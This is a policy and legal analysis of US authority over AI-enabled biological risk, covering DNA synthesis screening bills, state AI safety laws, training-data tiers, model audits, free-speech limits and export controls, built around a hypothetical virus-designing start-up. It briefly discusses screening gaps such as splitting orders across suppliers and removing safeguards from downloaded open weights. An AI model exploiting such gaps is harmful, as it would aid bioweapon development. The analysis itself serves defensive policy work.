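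California law may require suppliers to meet NIST's new standards. The framework recommends that suppliers use NIST standards "where available", and California law makes that recommendation mandatory. A state lawyer could therefore argue that suppliers must meet whatever standards NIST publishes next. A supplier could respond that AB 1864 excludes any later federal supplement. The legislature could add a sentence clarifying whether suppliers must follow later NIST standards.

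AB 1864 still covers some orders that the 2026 screening policy misses because nobody involved takes federal money. If the start-up is in California, or its supplier makes the DNA there, the supplier must screen the order from January 1, 2027. Screening may not stop the sale in the first nine months, because the framework's older definition covers regulated agents and the start-up's virus is not one. From October 2027, the supplier would have to consider what the sequence does.

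Companies that sell nationwide would prefer one standard. Gammack praises California for acting, but warns that differing state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Since S. 3741 does not address state law, a court would probably let AB 1864 stand unless a supplier could not obey both laws or the state law obstructed the federal one. If Congress overrides state screening laws, it should delay the override until Commerce's rules take effect. Otherwise, California would lose its protection a year or more before the federal rules replaced it.

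### The June letter and the January deadline

Support for a federal mandate extends beyond biosecurity specialists. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports a June 3, 2026 call for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Nobel Prize-winning biochemist David Baker and cryptographer Martin Hellman also signed.

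Former White House officials, national security experts and leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA joined them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organize the letter. Its post *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the most weight to the company leaders. The letter describes "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds".

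Some of that agreement is easy to explain because, as ChinaTalk notes, screening puts most of the burden on DNA suppliers and very little on AI developers. An AI executive who signs is endorsing a rule for another industry, which is weak evidence that they would accept rules for AI models. The suppliers' signatures are more persuasive because suppliers would pay for the screening, although many already screen and would gain if their competitors had to do the same.

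The signatories asked Congress to act in the current session, and there is little time left. S. 3741, H.R. 10197 and H.R. 3029 will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Members could reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but the bills would get new numbers and start again in committee, and the House would have to pass H.R. 3029 a second time.

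NTI wants the new Congress to pass a merged bill early in its term. If S. 3741 became law unchanged in April 2027, Commerce would have until April 2028 to issue its rules, about six months after the 2026 screening policy takes full effect. The start-up's supplier could operate without a federal screening duty until April 2028, and probably longer if Commerce missed its deadline or gave companies time to adjust.

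### Arguments over a mandate

A screening mandate would end the cost advantage that careless suppliers now have. Gammack adds that screening also delays some orders, and that one supplier's failure can undo the work of all the others. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents universal screening as good for both the industry and security.

A mandate would also solve a problem that certification creates. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers and benchtop manufacturers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough uncertainty about individual suppliers that an attacker can't easily tell which one might let an order through.

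That last goal conflicts with public certification. Honest buyers need to know which suppliers qualify, but a founder with a harmful plan could use the same information to find the ones that don't. California's public compliance statements have the same drawback. If every supplier in the US market had to screen, a missing certificate would help the authorities find a company breaking the law, instead of helping an attacker find one operating legally.

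Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit, among the policy's main risks. As with the invented suppliers above, a large company might be able to afford an expensive audit that would drive a small competitor out of business, which would give it a reason to ask for one. Companies that sell screening software also have an interest in stricter rules, since a mandate would require suppliers to buy or build such software.

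This argument supports drafting a mandate carefully, but it is a weak reason to reject one altogether. S. 3741 would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and offer suppliers technical help. Congress could go further by subsidizing audits for small suppliers and requiring NIST to verify free, open-source screening tools on the same terms as commercial ones. The bill would also speed up review for universities and other institutions with good records, which would save time but could put new companies at a disadvantage.

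Foreign suppliers are harder to control. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, though that figure doesn't measure how much DNA they sell. S. 3741 covers any foreign company that sells to people in the United States, but the Attorney General would have trouble collecting damages from a company with no American office or assets, and a small package of DNA is easy to mail.

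Hopkins expects market access to help somewhat in spreading American screening abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt it for everyone. This seems plausible for large exporters, but much less so for a small company that serves its home market and only occasionally ships abroad. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, which would leave fewer places for such a company to operate without rules. ChinaTalk proposes that the United States raise screening in its AI talks with China, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

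The main technical objection to screening is that a buyer could split a dangerous sequence into small pieces and order them from several suppliers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supports the 2026 screening policy, has raised this concern. No supplier can solve the problem alone because each sees only its own orders. The shared system in S. 3741 is the right kind of answer, but it requires companies to submit information about their customers' designs, which drug developers guard closely. The bill calls for privacy-preserving methods and exempts customer information from public records requests. Commerce would still have to persuade customers that the system is secure.

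Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Her view is a good reason not to treat a screening law as a complete defense. It is a weak objection to the law itself, because most of the cost would fall on suppliers and their customers rather than the health budget.

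### What a mandate would do about the start-up

If a merged bill had passed, the start-up's supplier would have had to screen the order. The software might have flagged it because the altered virus resembles a worrying natural one, or because NIST's algorithm predicted a harmful function. It might also have missed the order, because the virus is not on any list and predictions of function remain uncertain.

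If the software did flag it, a reviewer would ask what the DNA was for. The founder planning an attack would send his business plan, and a real company with trained biologists and a medical project would look legitimate. The supplier might well fill the order, but it would have a record connecting the DNA to the company, and the FBI might have a report to compare with other information about the founder. Either the record or the report could supply the evidence that a prosecution under section 175(a) would otherwise lack.

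Screening could do more about the reckless founders, who have no reason to lie. If a reviewer asked whether anyone outside the company had assessed the project's safety, the founders would have to admit that nobody had. S. 3741 requires suppliers to verify a customer's "legitimacy" but lets Commerce define the term. Commerce could define it to include proof of an independent safety review for flagged orders, and the founders would have to get one before they received the DNA.

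## Finding authority over AI models and biological data

The start-up in the test case designed its virus before it ordered any DNA. To stop the project at the design stage, the government would need some power over the AI model or the data behind it. Federal officials could probably require an AI developer to report on biological risk, although no federal rule now requires this. They can test a model only if the developer agrees. They have no general power to make a developer protect a model from theft or keep it off the market.

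### Reports under the 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to a binding federal rule. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report how they protected their model weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. The companies also had to report the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

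The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower. This mattered because biological AI models are much smaller than leading chatbots. Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute that predicts and generates genetic sequences, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so only the biological threshold would have covered it.

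As the Mercatus Center notes, Biden based these demands on the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 statute that lets the President direct industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the President demand information needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey manufacturers. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

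No court decided whether section 705 covers biological safety tests. The government could argue that the military and the operators of critical infrastructure depend on AI, so officials need to know whether the leading models are safe and secure. A developer could reply that Congress wanted to know what industry can produce, and that a chatbot's answers about viruses have little to do with that. The government's argument is probably good enough to support a request for confidential reports, but not much more. Section 705 lets Commerce collect information, not set a security standard or delay a release, and Biden did not claim otherwise.

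Commerce ran a pilot survey and proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended both the reporting duty and an instruction for agencies to review their own data for anything that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, including by training an AI system. Section 705 remained in the statute, so a President could use it to demand reports again.

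A lawyer drafting such an order would first have to check whether the DPA was still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gives September 30, 2026, as the expiry date for most of the DPA's powers. The service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the permanent provisions. But section 705 itself lets the President keep demanding information for two years after the act lapses. A company could still challenge such a demand in court by questioning what remained of the act to administer.

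### Tests and promises that developers can refuse

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended federal evaluations of the biological weapons risks of leading models. CAISI can give officials an independent check on developers' findings, but it depends on the developers' cooperation. A company that expects a bad result can decline the test or release its model before testing ends.

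President Trump created another voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify based only on their cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or advance approval for new models.

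Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models for risks in areas including biosecurity. They also promised an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and board oversight. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord, which the President called "morally binding".

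The accord may still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. If an outbreak victim sued a developer for negligence, the victim's lawyer could ask why the developer had skipped controls that its competitors had promised to adopt. A company that signed and then ignored its promises might also face a claim from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, but both remedies would come after the harm.

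Another order that Trump signed on September 29 requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no duties on private companies. It also required a White House adviser to draft a new statutory definition by late November. Congress would have to adopt any new definition, which could change which products existing AI laws cover. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

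### Securing or withholding a model

An agency that buys an AI system can demand security measures in the contract, and export rules can restrict some transfers abroad. Neither gives officials general authority over models that private companies develop and sell in the United States. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that comprehensive federal oversight would need new legislation. It lists licensing, mandatory testing before release and the power to stop a deployment among the missing authorities.

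Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation by December 2, 2026, and states were acting in its absence, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The leading House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. The bill would give larger developers more duties, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

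The FRONTIER Act would give the government little power to act early. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Like the screening bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. The roundup also reports that Trahan is already reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte.

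### What the states require

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's more closely.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
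| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
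| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This includes harm from expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, but the definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A developer therefore has to assess what its model adds to existing sources, known as uplift.

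Neither state limits how much biological risk a model may pose. Each company writes its own thresholds, as the leading developers already did, and a state attorney general can punish it for ignoring them or misleading the public about them, but not for setting weak ones. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban.

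State laws do more about security than federal law does. California requires a large developer's plan to explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which matters because outsiders can rarely see how a company tests its models.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran its biological tests and had its filters switched on everywhere. But auditing a company against its own plan cannot correct a plan whose requirements are too weak.

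The biggest gap for biology is the computing threshold. Evo 2 used about a fiftieth of the computing power needed to fall under either state's law, and a nonprofit or university laboratory would rarely have $500 million in revenue. The laws therefore cover chatbots that might explain a design, but mostly don't cover the specialized models that could produce one. A legislature could fix this by copying the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order, though that would also put duties on academic scientists who have no compliance staff.

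### The effort to override state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, but an executive order cannot override a state statute on its own. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

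The FTC followed in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement arguing that federal law already displaces some conflicting state AI rules, but courts no longer have to defer to the agency's interpretation. The administration has had more success with direct pressure. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) recounts how the White House told Utah's Senate leadership in February 2026 that a bill requiring AI safety plans was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

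Congress could settle the matter by statute. A House draft in June proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19, Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Courts might then have to decide which laws are more protective, which could be hard if a state law had a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

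Industry has a reasonably strong argument for one national standard on biological risk. An outbreak crosses state lines, and a developer cannot easily run a different model in each state. Keith reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill and opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic interstate risks to the federal government. But Fiefia also called three years "a lifetime in AI". If Congress displaced the state laws before replacing them with federal duties, nobody would have to report a dangerous biological capability to any government.

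### Controlling the data instead

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham Law School and colleagues propose to control the most dangerous training data and leave most models alone. A biological AI model learns from experiments that measured how changes in a sequence alter an organism. If its training data leaves out the riskiest measurements, the model should be worse at predicting the riskiest changes.

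On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss the proposal's five biosecurity data levels, numbered 0 to 4. The numbering resembles that of the biosafety levels laboratories use to match precautions to danger. Level 0 data would need no special control, and restrictions would tighten as the levels rise. A dataset's level depends on what it would enable a model to do, not only on which pathogen it describes. Measurements of how many different mutations affect a virus's spread between people, unlike the genome of a garden plant, would be likely candidates for the upper levels, even if the virus was not on any list.

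The framework could start with NIH grant conditions and become a mandatory federal regime later. The choice of who assigns the levels matters a good deal, because a scientist may not know in advance what a model will learn from a dataset. The Belfer Center describes a similar tiered system from Allison Berke, also of Johns Hopkins, that divides the work among agencies:

- the health department would issue the governance rules
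- NIST would write the technical and auditing standards
- CAISI would reassess the risks as AI improves
- the Commerce Department's export bureau would handle transfers abroad
- the White House science office would coordinate the others

That arrangement uses each agency's expertise but spreads responsibility widely. Someone would still need the final say when the health department wanted to release data for vaccine research and the export bureau objected.

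Controlling access to this data is legally attractive because the government already pays for much of it. Pannu and Bloomfield argue that the United States should lead because its laboratories produce most of the high-tier data. NIH has long required researchers to apply for access to sensitive human genetic records, so scientists are familiar with controlled access.

Two other federal measures aim to protect genetic data, but neither would stop an American company from training a model on dangerous pathogen data. Executive Order 14117, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to Americans' Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), aims to keep Americans' personal data, including genetic data, away from countries of concern. A pending bill, H.R. 10568, would have the government's cybersecurity agency protect genetic data systems, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan,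 Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

Critics have good objections to restricting biological data. Scientists have already put a huge number of viral sequences in public databases that the United States shares with Europe and Japan, and nobody can recall the copies. Restrictions could slow the scientists who track new variants or design vaccines. The Belfer Center notes that separating beneficial from harmful biological data is not straightforward, because the same measurement may serve both purposes.

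Missing data may also be easy to replace. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. In 2025 Black and colleagues, a group that included Pannu, reported that further training on human-infecting viruses restored some of the abilities the developers had tried to keep out of the model. That result is a reason to rely less on developers voluntarily omitting public sequences and more on controlling new experimental measurements, which an attacker could not download and would find slow and expensive to reproduce.

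Existing policy is another obstacle. Since 1985, the government's policy under National Security Decision Directive 189 has been to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted where possible and to classify them when national security requires secrecy. The data levels would add a middle category of unclassified results that only approved users could see. A President can change the directive, but scientists would probably resist. Agencies would also need to make the new conditions clear before laboratories accepted funding.

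### Licensing private auditors

The Belfer Center prefers to supervise the models. It adopts an idea from Gillian Hadfield, an economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for a market of private regulators. The government would set a safety level and license expert firms to test whether developers meet it. Developers would have to pay for the tests, and the firms could impose requirements and fines on them.

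The argument for private firms is mostly about staff. An agency needs people who understand both machine learning and dangerous biology, and AI companies can pay them much more than the government does. A licensed auditor could match those salaries and update its tests without waiting for a new regulation.

Auditors who depend on their clients may be lenient with them, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The Belfer Center would therefore have developers fund the system without choosing or directly paying their auditors, and would limit auditors' ability to take jobs at companies they had examined. Its proposal also scales duties to a model's capabilities and risks, which addresses the complaint from critics such as David Sacks that complex rules favor large companies. The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this design. According to Fathom, it would license competing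 verifiers and let the government revoke the license of any verifier whose work proved inadequate.

Congress would be legally safer letting private auditors recommend fines and having an agency impose them. The Supreme Court has long been wary of laws that hand government power to private parties. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private body's role in running a federal program because the agency kept control of the decisions.

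Audits would be more useful than data controls against the misuse of commercial chatbots, because an auditor can examine a chatbot's filters, its account monitoring and the security of its weights, none of which depends on a particular dataset. Data controls would be more useful against the misuse of specialized design models, because they could limit what a small biological model learns even if no one audited it. Data controls could also begin sooner, because agencies can attach conditions to grants now, while mandatory audits need a statute.

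### Speech, code and model weights

Any law that restricts instructions, software or data may face a First Amendment challenge. Courts have protected written instructions even when a criminal might use them. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so.

People who intend to help a criminal get much less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that ruling only, that it meant to help criminals. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. These decisions support a criminal law like section 842(p), which requires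 intent or knowledge, much more than they support a law that punishes a developer because a stranger got a dangerous answer from its chatbot.

Courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that they were. Developers argue that the answers are protected because developers shape them through training and because users have a right to receive information. Opponents argue that no person chose the words.

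The law on software is somewhat clearer. Federal appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code can be protected speech. But the *Corley* court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The Supreme Court has not decided how far code is protected.

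No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A developer could compare them to source code that researchers exchange and study. The government could answer that weights are billions of numbers that a person cannot read as an argument or explanation, and that people mainly use them to run a machine. The government has the better argument if a law narrowly targets a proven dangerous capability. Its case would be weak if the law let officials reject a model because they disliked its political answers.

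Data may get more protection than weights because people can read data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the creation and sharing of information as speech when it struck down limits on selling and using doctors' prescription records for marketing. A mandatory data regime would therefore be harder to defend for a private laboratory's own results than for results the government paid for on clear terms.

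Reporting duties are easier to defend, especially when the reports are factual and confidential. Requirements to make public statements are harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because the law forced them to speak on contested subjects. An AI developer might raise the same objection to a requirement that it publish its view of catastrophic risk. A state could reply that some disclosures, such as the number of failed safety tests, are facts about a product.

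### What *Progressive* allows

An order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, even though the government claimed it would harm national security.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best precedent for an exception. *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction after finding that publication could cause grave and irreparable harm. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted nuclear weapons information and authorized injunctions to protect it.

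The injunction lasted about six months. Other people worked out similar information from public sources, a newspaper published it, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. The magazine then printed the article. *Progressive* is therefore a trial judge's preliminary decision that no higher court has endorsed.

The government's case for blocking publication of a virus design would be weaker in one important respect than its case against an article about a nuclear bomb, because no statute makes dangerous biological information secret from the moment someone creates it or authorizes an injunction against publishing it. Several justices in the Pentagon Papers case gave weight to the lack of a statute authorizing an injunction. The government could argue that a working design for a contagious virus is more directly dangerous than the bomb article, because making the virus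 requires no scarce uranium or plutonium. But it would have to prove that the design probably worked, which may be impossible without building the virus.

Officials have usually asked scientists for restraint instead. In 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that two journals leave out key details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. The board changed its position in 2012 after reviewing revised versions, and the journals published both papers. No court had to decide whether the government could have stopped publication.

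If weights are speech, a law requiring a license before release would be a prior restraint too. Congress could make the law more likely to survive a court challenge by defining the dangerous capability precisely, setting a short deadline for the agency's decision, and requiring the government to be the one that goes to court. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

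### Models that anyone can download

All of these powers are weakest once a developer has published a model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can close an account, improve a filter or give logs to an investigator with a warrant. But anyone who downloads published weights can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and train it further. The developer will have no record of what they asked and cannot remove their copy by deleting the original file.

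Open release also has large benefits. A university can study an open model without paying for each use, a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and outside researchers can look for dangerous abilities that the developer missed. Biden's order acknowledged both the risks and the benefits, and asked for a consultation on open weights instead of restricting them. The Commerce Department's July 2024 report recommended monitoring the risks because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time.

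A court order after release would probably fail for the same reason that the injunction in *Progressive* did. An American court also has little power over a company that posts its weights from abroad. The law is most useful before release, when a developer can still test the model, leave out dangerous data or restrict access to the riskiest version.

A narrow rule would require independent biological testing before the open release of any model above a set level of capability. Computing power is a poor measure of biological capability, because a small specialized model may be more dangerous than a large general one. A short test of what a model can predict about human viruses would be more accurate. Choosing the test would be contentious, and if it were published, attackers could use it to choose which models to download.

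### The model behind the start-up's virus

If the start-up's staff had used a leading commercial chatbot, its filters might have blocked them. California would require the developer to follow its published plan for keeping such filters working. If the filters failed, the developer would have no duty to report the conversations, because California's list of reportable incidents covers harm from a catastrophic risk only once the harm has occurred, and nobody in the test case is ill.

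The developer could choose to warn the FBI. Federal privacy law lets communications providers voluntarily disclose a customer's messages if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Courts have not settled how that law applies to chatbots. A developer that saw the founder describe his plan to release the virus would have a strong reason to call, but one that saw only the reckless founders' technical questions might not think there was an emergency.

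California law might treat the two versions differently even after an outbreak. If the founder released the virus deliberately, the chatbot might have given expert-level help with a biological weapon. In the reckless version, the founders were making a medical product, so the developer could argue that there was no weapon and nothing to report. The legislature could close that gap by extending the law to expert-level help in creating any agent likely to cause an outbreak, whatever the user's purpose.

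If the staff used an open biological model on their own computers, no outside account or log would exist. The scientist's written warning and the files on the company's machines might be the only evidence of how the staff designed the virus.

Data levels could have made the design less accurate if the model's developer had followed them. They would be less effective if the start-up could apply for the data itself, because its project sounds plausible and might well win approval. An agency could require an outside safety review before granting access, as it could for flagged DNA orders. The reckless founders would then face the review earlier, before they had a design.

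An auditor would do less about this company, because it would test whether the chatbot's safeguards worked across many users and could not be expected to notice one start-up among millions of accounts.

The founders might also publish the design to impress investors. The government could ask them not to, but to get an injunction it would have to rely on *Progressive* without a statute like the one Judge Warren had. As with funding conditions, it would have a stronger legal basis for regulating the laboratory work, because the founders' right to publish a sequence, if they have one, does not include a right to make the virus.

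## Using export controls, sanctions and investment review

Export controls, sanctions and investment review can bind private companies that take no federal money, whereas funding conditions cannot. But each applies only when there is a foreign connection, such as an overseas customer, a Chinese investor or a laboratory employee who is not American. Officials may therefore be able to stop an American company from sending a virus design abroad even if they cannot stop it from designing the virus.

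### What needs an export license

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports of technologies and other items, and certain high-risk activities by Americans, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a May 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's control list has several entries for biology.

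| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1C351 | Listed human and animal pathogens and toxins |
| 1C354 | Listed plant pathogens |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and modified organisms that carry certain genes from a listed agent |
| 2B352 | Laboratory and production equipment, including automated synthesizers designed to make DNA or RNA longer than 1,500 nucleotides with an error rate below 5% |
| 2D352 | Software for those synthesizers that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data |
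| 1E001 | Technology, meaning technical information, for developing or producing the listed agents and genetic elements |

The pathogen entries include some agents that are not on the select agent list, such as the yellow fever and chikungunya viruses, so a lawyer has to check both lists. The rules are strictest for the pathogens and genetic elements. Companies can ship the equipment more freely to members of the Australia Group, whose governments coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports.

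An altered virus may need a license if it carries genes specific to a listed one, but a virus built entirely from unlisted ones is not on the control list. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring a license for almost any item, even ordinary glassware, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to make biological weapons. An exporter also counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability of such use. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular export needs a license, regardless of what the company suspected.

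The biology entries barely cover AI. A biological AI model that only proposes sequences probably falls outside the software entry, which covers programs for controlled synthesizers. In January 2025, BIS added some advanced laboratory instruments to the list, partly because they produce the detailed data used to train biological AI models.

### Whether the rules cover model weights

The control list no longer has an entry for AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security created one in January 2025. One of Commerce's reasons was that the models could help develop chemical or biological weapons, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The entry applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more and exempted published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. It therefore had the same gap for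 specialized biological models as the state AI laws.

Commerce told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce that rule, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. A lawyer who checked only the code in mid-2026 would not have learned that the control was unenforced. BIS removed the text in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

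AI models remained subject to export law after the entry was removed. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

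Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

Commerce could send a letter like the one in June about a model that helps users make dangerous agents, although the June letter did not concern biology. The legal basis for such a letter would be uncertain. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power is a service, not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The November rule departs from that advice for advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed legislation.

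A chatbot user likewise receives the model's answers but not its weights. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, but this would more easily justify blocking those answers than suspending the whole model.

A company would also have trouble getting a court to decide the question. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. The company could still claim that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory power.

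### A foreign researcher in an American laboratory

Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. Suppose a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa joins a company's laboratory in Boston, and her supervisor shows her an unpublished method for producing a listed virus. The regulations treat that disclosure as an export to China, known as a deemed export, and the company needs a license before she sees the method. It would not need one if she were a lawful permanent resident or had asylum in the United States.

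The answer could change if she worked at a university. The regulations don't cover published information or information from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. If the method came from a project that the university meant to publish, the supervisor could teach it to her without a license. The university would lose that protection if it let a sponsor veto publication, although it may give the sponsor time to remove its own trade secrets or file a patent. The exclusion covers only information, so mailing a sample of the virus abroad would still require a license.

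These exclusions protect open science, but they also mean that a scientist may need a license to email an unpublished method to one colleague in China but not to post it online for everyone. Since 2020, Commerce has made an exception to the publication rule for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which stay under export control even after someone posts them on the internet. A sequence file that a synthesizer can read is fairly similar, but an exception for biology would affect far more legitimate research and would face a First Amendment challenge.

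Baker wants officials to decide what counts as a deemed export in synthetic biology, and to publish the answer so that companies and universities can rely on it and be held to it. A useful official reading would have to settle at least these questions:

- whether the design of an unlisted virus can be controlled technology because of what software predicts the virus would do
- whether a design made on a computer counts as fundamental research before anyone has decided to publish it
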